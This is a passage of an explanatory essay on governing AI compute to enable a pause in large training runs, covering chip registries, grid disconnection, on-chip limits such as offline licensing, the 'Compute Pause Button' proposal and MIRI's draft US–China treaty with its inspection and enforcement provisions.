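A registry could also show who owns clusters such as the one at DayOne's site in Malaysia. If sellers had to report each transfer, a government would already know which company to order to stop when a halt began.

The US couldn't run such a system alone. It would need Taiwan's help to track chips at TSMC's factories and the Netherlands' help to control ASML's machines. Neither country's help would give it much control over Huawei's existing production.

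### Cutting off electricity

Electricity is more useful for finding data centers than for controlling them. Large sites need transmission lines that satellites can see, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. They also suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data center.

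Ansari rates this kind of rough monitoring "currently deployable". Disconnecting a site from the grid would stop its chips within hours, whoever owned them, but it would also stop everything else there. Refusing to connect new sites would be less disruptive but would leave existing sites running.

Disconnection is therefore a last resort, mainly against a company such as Google or Meta that defied an order at its own data centers.

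### Building limits into chips

A chip that blocked its own use in a forbidden training run would remove much of the need to trust its owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reviews several ways to make chips do this and estimates how long each would take to develop.

| Mechanism | How it works | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip stops or slows down when it has used up a licensed number of operations | Within a year, through a firmware update | Owners might forge licences or tamper with the firmware |
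| Fixed sets | Equipment limits how many chips can exchange data quickly | Less than a year | New training methods need less communication |
| Tamper-proof caps | A sealed supervisor processor counts the operations behind a model and stops at the limit | Several years | A developer might split a run into smaller ones |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts the model so that it runs only on approved hardware | 1 to 5 years | The developer can still train the model and use it internally |

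Offline licensing is the closest to a pause button, because an authority could stop chips all over the world by refusing to renew their licences, without needing an internet connection to them.

But refusing to renew licences would stop training quickly only if each licence covered little computation. Suppose each H100 gets a licence for 10²¹ operations, which lasts about 29 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. If the authority stopped renewing licences just after issuing them, 100,000 chips could still perform a total of 10²⁶ operations. One-day licences would reduce that to about 3×10²⁴, but every owner would need to renew daily. A simple count of operations also doesn't distinguish training from inference, so refusing renewals would shut down chatbots as well.

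Fixed sets of chips wouldn't hinder inference, which needs less communication between chips than training does. But like dividing a data center's network, they would restrict training only if it needs fast connections between many chips. The paper cites research at Google DeepMind in which models trained about as well with roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and concludes that limits on networking shouldn't be used alone.

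Ansari cites estimates that the stronger mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. A programme that started now would therefore finish between about 2032 and 2034. The hard part is making the mechanisms resist someone who wants to cheat. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could reach them through the firmware. Adding circuitry is a smaller obstacle, since in one design the security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

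Retrofitting installed chips might be faster. Scher and colleagues think it could take one to two years if authorities already knew where the chips were. Someone would have to open the servers or install new firmware, and an owner could refuse the update. For chips already in data centers, this approach therefore depends on the cooperation of the same providers it is supposed to replace as the enforcement point.

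### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining these controls in a "Compute Pause Button". Its technical part consists of the chip mechanisms above. Its traceability part includes a global registry of chip production, records of who holds each chip, and identity checks on large cloud customers. Its regulatory part adds export controls and production quotas modelled partly on those the US sets for makers of controlled drugs.

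An international body would set the limit on training and revise it as methods improved. The paper suggests testing new models on a broad set of tasks. If a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models, the body could lower the limit.

Cloud providers would have to deny large amounts of compute to unverified users, and could face fines or prosecution if they didn't. The paper cites the example of TD Bank, which US authorities fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly.

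The proposal assumes that chip-making equipment, chip production and access to large clusters will stay concentrated enough to control. It also assumes that political will, international cooperation and the necessary technology will arrive in time, but acknowledges that it doesn't show how to secure them.

Ansari lists the Pause Button among the proposals that depend on chip mechanisms nobody has yet built to the required standard. By the time they are ready, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to impose them. The Pause Button paper already addresses this objection by saying that its purpose is to describe what a pause requires, and that some parts could start earlier than others.

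That reply is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the system would probably collapse if any of its three parts were missing. Sales records, customer checks and export controls don't need new chips, so they could support a halt on the largest training runs years before tamper-proof caps were ready. Until then, inspectors would have to do work that the chips might later do automatically.

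### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

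The ban would apply to training runs that use more than about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach that threshold in under three hours, and 1,000 could reach it in 12 days. Orders to a dozen providers would miss many clusters of 1,000 chips. The treaty would therefore require countries to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the threshold.

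#### How countries would gather the chips

Large data centers could stay in place under their current owners. Inspectors would install cameras and measure power and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing and rerun some jobs to prove it. If inspectors couldn't verify a site, its chips would have to stay off. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely.

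Monitoring would begin on the first day at clusters above 10,000 H100e. It would reach clusters above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest would take up to two years, which seems to conflict with the treaty's deadline of 120 days for all covered clusters.

The plan relies heavily on chips and chipmaking already being concentrated. Scher and colleagues expect the first steps to cover most of the world's chips because relatively few sites house them. But they base that on a statistical curve fitted to known AI supercomputers, which provides little evidence about clusters that nobody has found. They also rely on the small number of chip factories to keep new chips from escaping oversight.

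Barnett and colleagues rate inspections and the tracking of chip shipments as highly ready technologically, but gathering chips into declared data centers as only moderately ready. Three of the treaty's four authors made those ratings, so the ratings aren't independent support for the treaty.

#### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Finding old chips would therefore still be worthwhile, though some people doubt it because new chips will soon outnumber them. The earlier calculations about residual compute support Scher and colleagues' argument.

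A more serious objection is that countries outside the treaty would keep training. MIRI replies that members could deny them chips, manufacturing equipment and cloud access, and that their existing hardware would gradually wear out. Members would also offer supervised compute to countries that joined and impose sanctions on those that didn't. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that, as a last resort, the treaty would allow narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

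This answer is much stronger if China joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might gain only about six months, within the range calculated earlier for a US-only halt.

A member could also leave the treaty, but the draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to give up or disable its large clusters. A government that broke the treaty instead could use its clusters immediately. Destroying the chips in advance would make cheating much slower, but everyone would also lose the permitted uses. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement. They mention remote switches that would let the US and China disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the main plan.

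Controls on compute could also be abused. Heim and colleagues warn that they can invade privacy and entrench authoritarian governments, and recommend exempting small-scale computing. The treaty's 16-chip limit is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, according to MIRI. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, and critics who favour slowing AI down argue that this would hold back research on making it safe.

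Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than inspectors would ever have. They also argue that limits on hardware would fail within years if research kept reducing the compute needed for training. The second argument is strong for a ban meant to last decades. But a halt of a year or two on the largest runs wouldn't need to track university clusters, and it could begin with the same large data centers that the treaty's inspectors would visit first.
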